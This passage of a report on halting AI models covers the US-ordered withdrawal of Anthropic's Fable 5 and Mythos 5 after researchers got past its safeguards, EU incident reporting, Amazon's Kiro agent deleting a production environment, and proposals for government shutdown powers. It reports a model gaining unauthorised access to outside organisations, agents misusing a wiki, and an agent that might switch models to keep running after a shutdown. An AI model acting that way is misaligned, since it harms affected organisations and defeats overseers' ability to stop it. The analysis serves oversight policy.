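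The Office later sent both OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In Anthropic's separate case, a recent model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, revealed the requests at a summit in Dublin and said they covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

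Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, notes that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. If duties apply only to released models, any laboratory, not just OpenAI, could have its most serious accidents before release without having any duty to the Office. The Act's recital on a model's development suggests that duties also apply before release, but it is not binding.

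Even under a broader reading of the law, providers could still fail to detect incidents. Outside researchers, not OpenAI, discovered that the agents had been using the German wiki for two months. The Next Web observes that a reporting system that relies on the provider to notice an incident first is weak when the provider misses it. The Commission would not say when it received OpenAI's report on the wiki, so outsiders cannot judge whether it arrived "without undue delay".

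### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing, and the US government learned of their report.

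The government's order reached Anthropic on Friday 12 June at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order suspended access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

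The halt was quick, as expected when a laboratory runs a model on servers it controls and receives a clear instruction. The difficulty was its scope, because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The order also covered foreigners in the United States, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough.

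Business customers would have made the sorting even harder. If a software firm in Ohio rents agents to a retailer that employs a French clerk, Anthropic sees only the software firm. It would have needed its customers, and their customers, to check every user's nationality and pass on the result. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider such controls. These would make a future order less disruptive, but every company in the chain would have to hold information about its users that it otherwise has no reason to collect.

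Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and they lost access to it for more than 18 days. If the invoice agent had run on Fable 5 with no substitute, the retailer would have been without the agent for 12 working days. At 5,760 payments per eight-hour day, the retailer would have had to make about 69,000 payments late or by hand. In practice, the software firm could have switched to another model from Anthropic or another laboratory, and the disruption would have depended on whether it had already tested the agent with that model.

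A program with a substitute model ready might use it to keep running after a deliberate shutdown. The stop command can prevent this if it specifies whether it applies to a model version or to the agent. The program is allowed to switch to an approved alternative when a laboratory withdraws a model version, but not when somebody has stopped the agent.

Even a perfect nationality check would have kept access for American users but hardly any Europeans, because nearly everyone at a European retailer was a foreign national under the order. A European company that depends on an American model therefore needs a substitute that the same order would not cover, such as a European model or an open-weight one on its own servers. The company also has little recourse in the EU. Article 93 lets the Commission restrict or withdraw a model, but it gives nobody a right to have one restored.

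The same dependence could make European officials cautious about using their own powers. After the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the bloc would pay "a very big price", as Soares reports. Researchers and civil-society groups still urged the Commission to use its new AI powers with confidence. An order against an American laboratory would test that confidence, because the US government has shown it can remove a model from Europe in an evening.

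No incident-reporting rule required anyone to notify the AI Office of the withdrawal, because it resulted from a foreign government's order rather than a serious incident. Customers learned of it from Anthropic's public statement.

The models came back in stages. The US government approved access to Mythos 5 for certain American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft may have waited longer, because Anthropic promised them only that it would restore access as quickly as possible.

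Before the return, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so some disruption for customers continues. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extremely strong. As with the Boeing 737 MAX, proof that a specific fault was gone therefore came before the restart. But nobody had published in advance what proof the government would accept.

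Anthropic also tested whether the fault had been dangerous, and found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did almost nothing to keep the capability from attackers. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the government has not published its reasons, so outsiders have only Anthropic's evidence.

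### Amazon's coding agent

Sometimes an agent does its damage before anyone can stop it. In one example, described by Gardhouse and Oueslati, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment in December 2025 and caused a 13-hour outage. Amazon disputed press accounts of the event in a public reply in February 2026. It attributed the interruption to user error, namely misconfigured access rights, and said that any other developer tool or a manual action could have caused the same problem. It also said that the interruption affected only one service, which customers use to review their cloud spending, in one region.

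The two accounts can both be true, since Kiro could choose a destructive action and somebody had given it rights that allowed the action to go through. Amazon's explanation makes the outage less significant and less mysterious, but the agent still matters because it may try many more actions in an hour than a careful engineer would. The 13 hours were the time it took to restore the service, not to stop the agent. A stop button would have made little difference to either. Narrower access rights, or a second person's approval before any deletion, could have prevented the outage.

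### Whether governments should be able to order a shutdown

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, is the best-known attempt to put government-ordered shutdowns into law. It would require developers to be able to suspend or shut down their models in response to severe risks. It and a related Senate bill, S. 5417, will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass them first. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be capable of a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it.

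The US government has meanwhile halted models without such a law. It used export controls to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Relying on voluntary agreements, it also asked OpenAI to delay the release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI did so under protest. Perez notes that the order to Anthropic is unpublished and its legal basis unstated. An executive order on AI from early June did not supply a legal basis, and it expressly declines to create compulsory licensing for new models. A statute could therefore limit the power to halt models that officials already exercise, as well as grant them such a power.

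One argument for letting governments order shutdowns is that a company under commercial pressure may hesitate when a government would not. OpenAI took three weeks to get from the June alert to the July halt, which is good evidence of hesitation. But a power to order a shutdown would not have helped Hugging Face, because nobody knew where to send the order. The intrusion ended on 13 July, and the two companies did not connect it to OpenAI's agents until 20 July. The June order worked within hours because its target was a named product of a known company.

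Governments could act sooner if they learned of problems sooner. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories. The leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI backed the idea the same day. Perez points out that the proposal concerns the pace of development and does not specify who may stop a running system. An evaluator who had seen the alert of 27 June might still have been the only outsider able to ask for a halt.

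The strongest argument against a broad power to stop models is that officials may use it by mistake. The earlier threshold for stopping an agent, which weighs the cost of a wrong stop against the harm prevented, applies here too. If wrongly withdrawing a popular model would cost 100 million users just €1 each, and there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, the withdrawal is worthwhile only if it would prevent more than €900 million of harm. A severe cyberattack could easily cause that much harm, but routine bug-finding that other public models can also do would not. Officials would need technical evidence to tell these cases apart, and in June they gave Anthropic only verbal evidence.

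Abuse is harder to assess, because the motive for an unpublished order can stay hidden, whether good or bad. A government could use a shutdown to punish a company or to pressure another country whose businesses depend on its models. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

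Perez goes further and would give authorities emergency power over the infrastructure that systems run on, and enforceable access to the evidence needed to justify a stop. Access to evidence would reduce mistakes, but it would do less to restrain a government acting in bad faith, so an independent court is also needed.

Like the lease, a shutdown order could expire unless someone renews it. An official could halt a model immediately for 72 hours on suspicion, but would need to show a court technical evidence to extend the halt. Under this rule, the order of 12 June would have expired the following Monday evening unless the government had produced its evidence. But 72 hours may be too short to analyse a new kind of attack, so the court would need technical experts on call and the power to grant short extensions.
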